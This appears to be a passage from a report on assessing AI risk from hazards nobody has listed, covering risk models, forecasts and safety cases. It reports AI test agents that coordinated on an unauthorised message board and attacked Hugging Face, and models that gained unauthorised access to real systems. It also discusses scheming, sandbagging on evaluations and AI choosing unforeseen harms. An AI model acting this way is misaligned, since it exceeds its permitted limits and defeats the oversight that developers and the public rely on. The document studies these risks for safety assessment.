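A developer can't rely on an old model's safe record to show that a new model is safe, because the new one may have abilities that no earlier model had. Even an unchanged model becomes more dangerous when somebody connects it to an email account or lets it run commands on a computer. Jackson and colleagues therefore want analysts to assess whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, and not just the models.

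People who misuse AI also adapt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Cl0p, a criminal group that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them and now increasingly just steals them. A model of the group's old method would soon be out of date, partly because defenders would have responded to that method.

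Finally, AI systems can interact with each other. A developer may test one copy of a model thoroughly and then run thousands at once, and these copies can divide up work, share discoveries or repeat each other's mistakes. All four causes can create new hazards and so raise the true risk.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult test of hacking skill. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI meant the agents to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had begun communicating on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face,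 a company that hosts AI models for others to use. These figures may be incomplete because OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the week from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had published risk categories that covered part of this. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangers to monitor, tracked cybersecurity and listed "undermining safeguards" as a subject for research. The outside evaluator METR had a closer match in its June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026). It sorted incidents partly by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its permitted limits, and its examples included breaking out of a closed test environment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had recently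 documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

None of these categories described hundreds of test agents organising an attack on an outside company. Redwood Research, which worked on the investigation with METR, reports that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have underestimated what they could do. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was surprising and "absolutely wild". It is debatable whether the list included this incident, as with Three Mile Island.

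In the second case, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

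Anthropic had come close to listing this hazard. In a February 2026 risk report, it assessed "sabotage risk", defined as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. Unauthorised access during a test would fit that definition only if it contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. But in an April report on a newer model, Anthropic reported observing "willingness to perform misaligned actions" to complete tasks. Anthropic had therefore described a related behaviour three months before its July disclosure, so the hazard looks more like an underappreciated risk than an unknown unknown.

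In both cases, an assumption about the test environment was a bigger problem than the published categories. OpenAI assumed its agents were isolated from each other, and Anthropic assumed its test was isolated from the internet. An analyst who assumed isolation would have left out both accidents, however many categories of harm she listed. An event tree with a branch for failed isolation could have included them, but she would still have needed a probability for that branch.

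### Searching by ability and consequence

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to find such branches. Its method works through the "aspects" of an AI system, much as a conventional PRA works through the parts of a plant. The aspects fall into four groups: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and permissions allow it to do), and the areas of life it could affect.

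Assessors ask how each aspect of an AI system could contribute to harm, whether the system is good or bad at something. A model that is good at persuasion might manipulate people, while one that is bad at arithmetic might give the wrong dose of a drug. Assessors also ask how aspects combine, and whether the lack of one would prevent the harm. They then trace pathways forward from an aspect to the harm it could cause and backward from a harm to the aspects it would require, which is similar to using event trees and fault trees together.

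The result is a set of risk bands, such as a range of severity and a range of likelihood, with a record of the assumptions behind them. Bands make sense when there are no failure records to support an exact figure. But like the engineer's range for *u*, a band may include values above and below a limit.

This kind of search is less likely to miss a hazard just because nobody has written about it. An assessor who considered the affordance "can exchange messages with other agents" might well have asked what a thousand hacking agents would do with it. But she would have had to know that the agents had that affordance, and OpenAI thought they didn't. Assessors also have to choose which combinations to examine, because a list of 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The list of aspects may itself be incomplete, since somebody had to write it.

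### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, chose a narrower problem and put numbers on it. They built nine models of how much damage criminals and hostile states could do with AI's help, following a method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model calculates the expected yearly loss from one type of attack:

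yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Modest increases in all four factors can therefore raise the loss more than a large increase in one.

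Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into stages, using a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and multiplying the chances of getting through each stage given success at the one before. They first estimate every factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, case studies and a specialist's review. Then they ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI of a given ability, defined by performance on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). For example, experts might estimate an attacker's chance of success with an AI model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

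Murray and colleagues studied one model in most detail, that of ransomware attacks on small companies by organised criminals. The model has ten factors, and each benchmark supplied five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers from one expert was 50 estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again.

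A computer turned these answers into probability distributions and drew from them many times. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a curve whose mean is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the lowest estimate is 100 attackers, the most likely is 200 and the highest is 1,500, the mean is 400, twice the most likely value. Small chances of very large numbers therefore raise the expected loss considerably. In the ransomware model, the mean loss based on the human experts' estimates was above the 75th percentile, so at least three quarters of the simulations produced a loss below the mean. Anyone who reports only the mean is giving a figure that the experts thought the loss would probably not reach.

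The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some seemed poor judges of their own uncertainty. Experts should usually give a wider range when their guess is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the other guesses varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

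Nine models require thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as those of the simulated experts. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because that AI could solve the easier ones too.

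In seven of the nine models, AI with October 2025 capabilities increased the expected loss, and AI that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. The expected loss fell in the other two models, which covered espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed the largest losses from the distribution and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

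The way they chose the nine scenarios also tends to exclude attacks that only AI would make possible. They favoured types of attack that had been common in the past and removed those that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking power stations. These rules are sensible for a small team that wants good data. The models also start from a number of human attackers, and there were none at Hugging Face. Multiplying by the number of attackers therefore gives an expected loss of zero for that kind of event.

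### What the workshop could not settle

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how much detail is worth including in these models. Some thought that with so little data, extra detail would only make the results look more exact than they were. A detailed model can represent how one step affects another, but a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, which can be badly wrong. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but a 50% chance if one skill decides all five. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by making each step depend on the previous one and on the AI's benchmark score.

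They were also concerned about coverage. If a model includes only a fraction of the possible scenarios, its total may be no more than a lower bound on the risk. That can help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. The total may not even be a lower bound if analysts overestimated the risk from the scenarios they did list, as critics thought the Reactor Safety Study had done in places. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) would require a guarantee that the worst outcomes can't happen and estimate probabilities for the rest. A guarantee removes the need to estimate a very small probability, but someone still has to describe the event it rules out.

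Workshop participants also disagreed about using language models to simulate experts. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive, so many participants wanted to find out whether models could replace some of them. Others objected that this would be circular, because the same kind of system would be both estimating the risk and causing it. A more capable model might also recognise that its answers affect how people regulate AI. Testing models against human experts is of limited help, because groups of human experts disagree with each other.

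Participants also disagreed about how often to update a risk model. Most preferred to update it after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new type of attack, rather than once a year. This works only if somebody notices the change, and several participants doubted that the few people who build these models could keep up.

They came closer to agreement on using several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions all rank one safeguard above another, that ranking deserves some trust even when their estimates of total risk differ widely. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they include every hazard, because models whose authors read the same reports may all omit the same one.

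### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

When no human attacker is involved, the analyst needs to know how often an AI will do something harmful. Testing alone is limited by the 3/*n* rule. Even if 1,000 test requests produce no harmful answers, the AI could still give three million harmful answers per billion requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same tests by estimating the probability that each request leads to the harmful behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. They can often calculate this probability from the model's output probabilities, even if it is one in a million. They then look at how the highest probabilities in the sample increase as the sample grows.

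The invented numbers in the table show the kind of pattern they extrapolate. A developer has measured the first two rows and wants to predict the others.

| Requests | Highest chance that one of them triggers the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 2,400 |

Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability moves a quarter of the way to zero, from −8 to −6, then to −4.5 and about −3.4. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a regular pattern like this. Jones and colleagues used the pattern to predict behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

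This improves on counting failures, because a developer can find a danger before anyone has seen it happen. But the developer has to specify the behaviour first. The test requests must also resemble the ones people will send later, and they won't if someone trying to misuse the system finds a new way of asking.

Tests of individual agents can also miss hazards that arise when many agents run together. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up an unauthorised message board. A developer who tested 1,000 agents separately would have about a 10% chance of seeing this happen, but with 30,000 agents running at once, the chance that at least one would do it is 95%. Other agents might join only if they found a board already there, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Extrapolating from those tests would give the wrong answer, however regular the pattern looked.

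### Writing disasters and pricing them

The first step in quantifying a harm that nobody has described is to describe it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a procedure for this from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate what they would lose in specific imaginary attacks, such as a radioactive bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has ever happened, but an insurer can estimate its losses because it knows which buildings and workers it covers nearby.

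Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who set insurance prices, estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The agency publishes the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, then writes another. Each new story moves a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one, which is the same as moving a scenario out of *u* and onto the list.

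The formal model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If catastrophe *k* happens λₖ times a year on average and costs ξₖ each time, its expected yearly loss is λₖξₖ. The agency's estimate adds these products for every observed and imagined catastrophe. An analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise sees the observed catastrophes but notices each imagined one only with probability πₖ. Carpenter and colleagues prove that her estimate falls short of the agency's by

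shortfall = (1 − π₁)λ₁ξ₁ + (1 − π₂)λ₂ξ₂ + …

where the sum covers the imagined catastrophes. Suppose the underwriters price one story at a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year and a loss of $100 billion, or $100 million a year on average. If the outside analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it herself, her expected shortfall is $70 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also prove that she will understate how widely the losses could vary. If she gradually becomes better at imagining catastrophes, the exercise has its greatest advantage in the early rounds. They add a rule for stopping, which is to write another story only if its expected benefits exceed the cost of writing and pricing it. If new kinds of catastrophe keep becoming possible, it may never be time to stop.

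The paper calls the shortfall a bias, but measures it from the agency's estimate rather than from the true expected loss. Suppose the underwriters in the example set the probability ten times too high, so that the true expected loss is $10 million. The agency's estimate is then $90 million too high, while the outside analyst's, which averages $30 million, is only $20 million too high on average. The formula still gives her a bias of $70 million. The proof therefore shows that speculation raises the estimate of risk, but whether it makes the estimate more accurate depends on the probabilities the underwriters set.

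Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, though they admit that those errors can't be checked against an imaginary disaster. The assumption is fairly plausible for a bomb in Atlanta, where insurers know the value of the property, but much less so for a new kind of AI accident. A specific story is also hard to price. There is almost no chance that a bomb will go off on one particular street corner on one particular Tuesday morning, so underwriters have to decide which similar attacks the story stands for, and their estimate depends heavily on how many they include.

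Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate has a clear advantage. Every detail added to a story makes it less probable but may make it more convincing, especially to its writer. Underwriters who didn't write it can give a frightening story a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues see this as protection against both panic and complacency.

The model also assumes that catastrophes strike independently and at a steady rate. The paper acknowledges that one attack may lead to others, and that damage to power grids and transport can affect financial markets. It raises the possibility that an AI system whose aims conflict with its developers' might choose harms that people had not imagined, because people would be less ready for them. Publishing a story could then make the catastrophe it describes less likely and others more likely, and the paper suggests keeping some stories secret.

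Carpenter and colleagues leave unimagined catastrophes out of the calculation because neither analyst can see them. That is reasonable for comparing the two analysts, but not for judging whether the total is below a limit. They warn that people who have written a hundred disaster stories may become overconfident and underestimate what is left. As with the company's incident file, one useful check would be whether truly new entries become rarer over time.

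Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, has since called on the US government to run the insurance exercise for the most severe AI risks. A trial would help show whether underwriters who price the same AI scenario separately arrive at roughly similar prices.

### Forecasting the total directly

Some forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any AI-related cause without listing the hazards. Unlike a PRA total, their estimate includes scenarios that nobody has described, because they define the event by its harm, as in the bet on a release of poison.

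The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a panel of experts for such estimates. In September 2026 it also launched an automated dashboard, which takes the median of forecasts by four leading AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and reports these figures:

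| Event | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The AI models forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months. Together with the 0.47% forecast by the end of 2030, this implies that the yearly risk would rise more than tenfold within a few years. When the models assumed faster AI progress over the next six months, at the top quarter of each model's own forecast range, the forecast chance of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

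The forecasts differ widely. For 2050, the four AI models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a figure of 25%, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In another survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This does not necessarily contradict the 0.3% estimate, because the survey used a much lower bar for catastrophe. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough. By some estimates, cybercrime already costs more than that.

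In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject forecasts of human extinction by AI as a basis for policy. They argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event comes about. Insurers have such a record and astronomers tracking an asteroid have such a theory, but neither exists for human extinction by AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a percentage makes it seem more reliable than it is.

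They also argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting such rare events. Suppose one forecaster assigns a 2% probability to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another assigns 0.2%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 13% if the first forecaster is right and 82% if the second is. Seeing none of them happen would therefore favour the lower figure by only about six to one, and nobody has a hundred independent chances to observe an AI catastrophe. A forecaster's estimates of these risks can be far too high or far too low even if their record on other questions is excellent.

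Defenders reply that such forecasts can be tested indirectly. One way is to score the same forecasters on questions that do have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people who have predicted exceptionally well in the past, on its standard benchmark. Another is to ask about events that should become more common if a catastrophe is on the way, such as serious cyberattacks by AI agents, and see who predicts those best. A third is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in 2021. It rewards each forecaster for predicting the median answer of another skilled group, so the reward doesn't depend on the catastrophe happening.

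These tests are better than nothing, and the second is probably the most useful, because it would reveal a forecaster who was repeatedly surprised by incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The first works only if skill at ordinary questions carries over to extremely unusual ones. Reciprocal scoring encourages people to think carefully about what other careful people would say, but two groups that overlook the same hazard will still earn full marks for agreeing. The four AI models on the dashboard may have a similar weakness, because they were trained on much of the same text.

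Everett and Dezfuli estimated *u* for rockets by subtracting the risk of the listed scenarios from a total that came from counting failed launches. An analyst could do the same subtraction with an overall forecast for AI, but an expert who gives 2% for an AI catastrophe may have reached it by thinking about the same few scenarios and adding something for the rest. If the listed scenarios came to 1.5%, the remaining 0.5% would be that expert's own guess at *u*, and the subtraction would add no evidence for it.

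## What an AI safety case can claim about unlisted hazards

An AI developer that has searched for hazards and tested its model still has to decide whether to release it. It can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

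### The step that carries the conclusion

A safety case starts from a top claim, divides it into subclaims, and supports each of these with evidence. Suppose a developer's top claim is that releasing a model will not lead to severe harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Its case has four subclaims:

1. The model can't give serious help to people attacking computer networks.
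2. It can't give serious help to people making biological weapons.
3. It can't escape the company's control.
4. It has no other way of causing severe harm.

The first three subclaims could all be true of a model that goes on to cause a disaster in some fourth way, so the conclusion depends on the last subclaim, the completeness claim. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require a safety case that divides a claim by hazard to include an explicit "side-claim" that all the hazards have been identified and considered, both individually and in combination.

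The developer can test the model for the first three dangers, but good results would not support the completeness claim. Suppose a reviewer is 60% confident in that claim before testing, and let *q* be the chance that the model passes every test. The tests look only for the three listed dangers, so *q* is the same whether or not a fourth exists. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence after the model passes is

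0.6*q* / (0.6*q* + 0.4*q*) = 0.6

She has learned nothing about unlisted hazards from the scores. She could learn something if the testers also read through the model's output for anything strange. If an unlisted hazard had a 30% chance of showing up that way and nothing did, her confidence that there are none would rise from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 68%.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a developer might support the completeness claim with evidence that analysts diligently applied a well-accepted hazard analysis method. This approach is reasonable where the method has a track record. In the Danish distillation plant trial, for example, desk methods found about 90% of the hazards the team eventually knew about. AI developers have no comparable record for their own methods.

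### Combining confidence in the parts

If a case has five necessary subclaims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, her confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, provided they are independent. Whatever the dependence between them, it must be between 75% and 95%. It is 75% if no two of the subclaims can be false together, because the five 5% doubts then add up to 25%. It is 95% if one mistake would make all five false at once. In general, with doubts *d*₁ to *d*ₙ,

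1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ≤ confidence in all ≤ lowest confidence in any one

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

Suppose one of the five is a completeness claim in which she has only 60% confidence. Her confidence in the whole case is then between 40% and 60%, or about 49% if the subclaims are independent. Even if she were certain of the other four, her confidence in the whole case would be only 60%.

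A model with an unlisted hazard may never cause severe harm, so the remaining 40% isn't the probability of a disaster. To estimate that probability, she would also need the chance of harm if the case is wrong, which Ord and colleagues found hard to estimate for particle colliders.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried such a calculation on part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part covered new types of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. The developer would instead promise to detect any such attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The argument had seven elements, made up of these three stages and four supporting assumptions, such as that no time is lost between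 stages.

With illustrative confidence levels between 60% and 90% for the seven elements, multiplying them gave 17% confidence in the whole, while adding up the doubts left zero confidence. Being 95% confident in the whole would require about 99.3% confidence in each element. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, especially as some elements are predictions about people, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product.

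Barrett and colleagues also tried to make such predictions more reproducible. Like Murray and colleagues, they had a language model play the experts, but with 50 copies and up to five rounds of estimates. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. They then used the panel to assess known objections to the template. It estimated a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and a 71% chance that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. Ten runs produced similar answers, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The panel was also limited to objections that somebody had already written down.

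When confidence in each subclaim is multiplied, every extra subclaim lowers the total. If the developer in the five-part example deletes the completeness claim, the calculated confidence rises from 49% to 81%, although the argument is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this effect, but replied that an argument with a part cut out is no longer logically sound, and they allow the calculation only for sound arguments. In August 2025 they added a note saying they no longer recommended either multiplying confidence or adding doubts for general use.

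Their replacement, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) set out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, depends on why the subclaims support the conclusion. If two independent methods check for the same fault, the doubts multiply. With doubts of 5% and 10%, the combined doubt is only 0.5%. If the subclaims cover separate hazards, the reviewer takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and other cases for 10%, and confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%:

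0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

They multiply this by their confidence that the division is complete and has no overlaps. At 99% confidence, the result is 89.6%. At 60%, it would be 54%, so their confidence in the division still limits the total.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the last group could mean "everything else". That would make the division complete by definition, as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category did. But someone still has to estimate what share of the risk belongs in that group and how well the developer has controlled it. Both estimates require a judgment about *u*, the risk from unlisted hazards.

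Many practitioners distrust attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed the practice negatively and only one viewed it positively.

### Recording doubts

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for building and reviewing safety cases, uses probabilities only as a secondary check. The team building the case first checks that the conclusion follows from the subclaims and that the evidence for each subclaim is strong. It then searches for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim in the case if they proved correct. Anyone can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to any step. Until someone investigates the doubt, that step and everything that depends on it count as unsupported. The team can refute the doubt, change the system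 or the argument, or record the doubt as residual if the risk is small enough to accept.

The team stops searching for doubts when it is confident that none of those remaining could change the decision. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* describes the ideal as being so confident that no new information would change one's opinion. It adds that, more realistically, one "cannot imagine any such information". But a less imaginative team will reach that point sooner.

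A reviewer could still raise the doubt "there is a hazard we have missed" against the completeness claim. The team would find this very hard to refute, and they would have to judge the size of the risk to accept it as a residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem in the cyber case. Developers propose monitoring because they can't foresee every new type of attack, but the monitoring may miss one for the same reason. Nobody can convincingly assess the risk of an attack they can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm whatever its cause.

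Eliminative argumentation measures confidence by counting the doubts, called defeaters, that people have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing the result as *x*|*y*, where *x* is the number of defeaters resolved and *y* is the number identified. A team that has resolved eight out of ten has a confidence of 8|10. This isn't a probability of 80%, and the method doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved defeater should add.

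The notation at least shows how many doubts people have considered, so a reader can tell 3|3 from 300|300. But neither number includes doubts that nobody has raised. If an outside reviewer raises five new doubts, 8|10 becomes 8|15, although the system is no more dangerous than before. A developer that wanted a perfect score could get one by resolving the known doubts and not looking for more.

Comparing independent reviews gives some indication of how many defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case) are missing. Suppose two teams each find 20 defeaters, and 16 appear on both lists. The second team found 80% of what the first team found, so if it found the same share of all defeaters, there are about 25 in total, of which the teams have found 24. If only five appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 80, of which the teams would have found 35. Ecologists estimate animal populations in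 a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things.

### Arguing that a model lacks the ability

Some developers try to avoid listing hazards by arguing that a model is incapable of causing severe harm. This argument can be convincing for a weak system. For example, we don't need a list of possible disasters to be confident that a chess program can't design a virus.

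Google DeepMind published a safety case of this type for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

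An argument like this covers schemes that nobody has described, as long as they require both abilities. A case that names each hazard would miss them. But the argument assumes that every route to severe harm requires both abilities, which is also a completeness claim. The advantage of this claim is that it's easier to challenge, because a critic needs only one counterexample.

It also assumes that the tests reveal what the model can do. They won't if the model deliberately does badly on them (sandbagging), or if someone later finds a better way to bring out its abilities. The tested system must also match the one in use, including its tools and the number of copies running.

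Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer could hardly argue that models of that strength were incapable of serious cyberattacks. It would have to argue that its safeguards could contain such models, or that the models could be trusted not to attempt such attacks.

### What outside reviewers found

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to review DeepMind's case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Most of the reviewers worked with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and one came from SaferAI. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses, but found important gaps.

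They looked for ways to cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital led to more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes and losses of over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything.

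These were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. But they undermine DeepMind's reason for thinking that a model would need exceptional stealth, which was that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm.

The reviewers also found the scope unclear. DeepMind's safety policy covers misuse, AI research by AI systems, and misalignment, but the reviewers noted that it leaves out combinations of these, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. The case didn't define severe harm or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

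The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters, but had not estimated the risk from them or explained why it was acceptable. Because these and other defeaters were unresolved, the reviewers concluded that they could not assess the residual risk or the overall confidence in the case.

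The review judged the safety case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or only as research. If it was only research, some of the gaps matter less. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review isn't an independent test of that framework.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" from older industries but left out much of the method. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write safety cases for a model's release, and treat the model as safe because testers have not found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft is safe because of decisions throughout its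 design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

They also find it unclear which hazards an AI safety case should include and who should decide. Many cases cover only catastrophes. They ask whether a developer accidentally training a model to pursue the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars.

They recommend keeping a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and what the developer has done about each. A dated log would let an outsider see how often the developer was still discovering new hazards, though it wouldn't make the list complete. The top claim in their example safety case is that an AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. The example supports this claim by examining deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction. They present these as two hazards of many, so even perfect evidence on both would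 leave the top claim unproved.

### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned more than a decade ago that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This bias is a particular problem for the claim that the list of hazards is complete, because the developer's staff have little reason to look for a hazard that would delay their product.

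Defenders of safety cases largely accept the warning. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls it valid. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the framework, recommends actively searching for defeaters and building "countercases", arguments for the opposite conclusion. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three countercases and, as Leveson advises, began by trying to show that the system was unsafe.

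Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. In their example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought they found it partly because they weren't inclined to believe the system was safe. Outside review can find hazards that insiders miss, but it corrects only for biases that come from motives, so it won't reveal a hazard that neither side has thought of.

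Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a more basic objection in 2025. He argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", documents written to approve a decision already made. This fairly describes good practice, but a developer under commercial pressure may still produce the paper version. A risk report has the advantage that it can describe a danger without having to conclude that the danger is acceptable.

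### What a defensible case would state

The developer in the first example could make a narrower top claim, that this version of the model, with these tools and no more than 500 copies running at once, can't cause severe harm through network attacks, biological weapons or escape. It would separately describe how it had searched for other hazards, how many the latest review had added, and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The people deciding on release would still have to judge the risk from unlisted hazards, but they could see that the tests hadn't settled it.

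The case should also say when it stops being valid. DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below its warning level for a dangerous ability, models developed before the next regular round of tests would too. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to improve some of these abilities because the abilities make products more useful. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

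A safety case is also easier to support if it covers only a short period. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when a new aircraft enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and can then extend that confidence as flying experience accumulates. An AI developer could likewise extend its case as long as the system and its uses changed little. A new model, or new tools for the old one, would need a new case.

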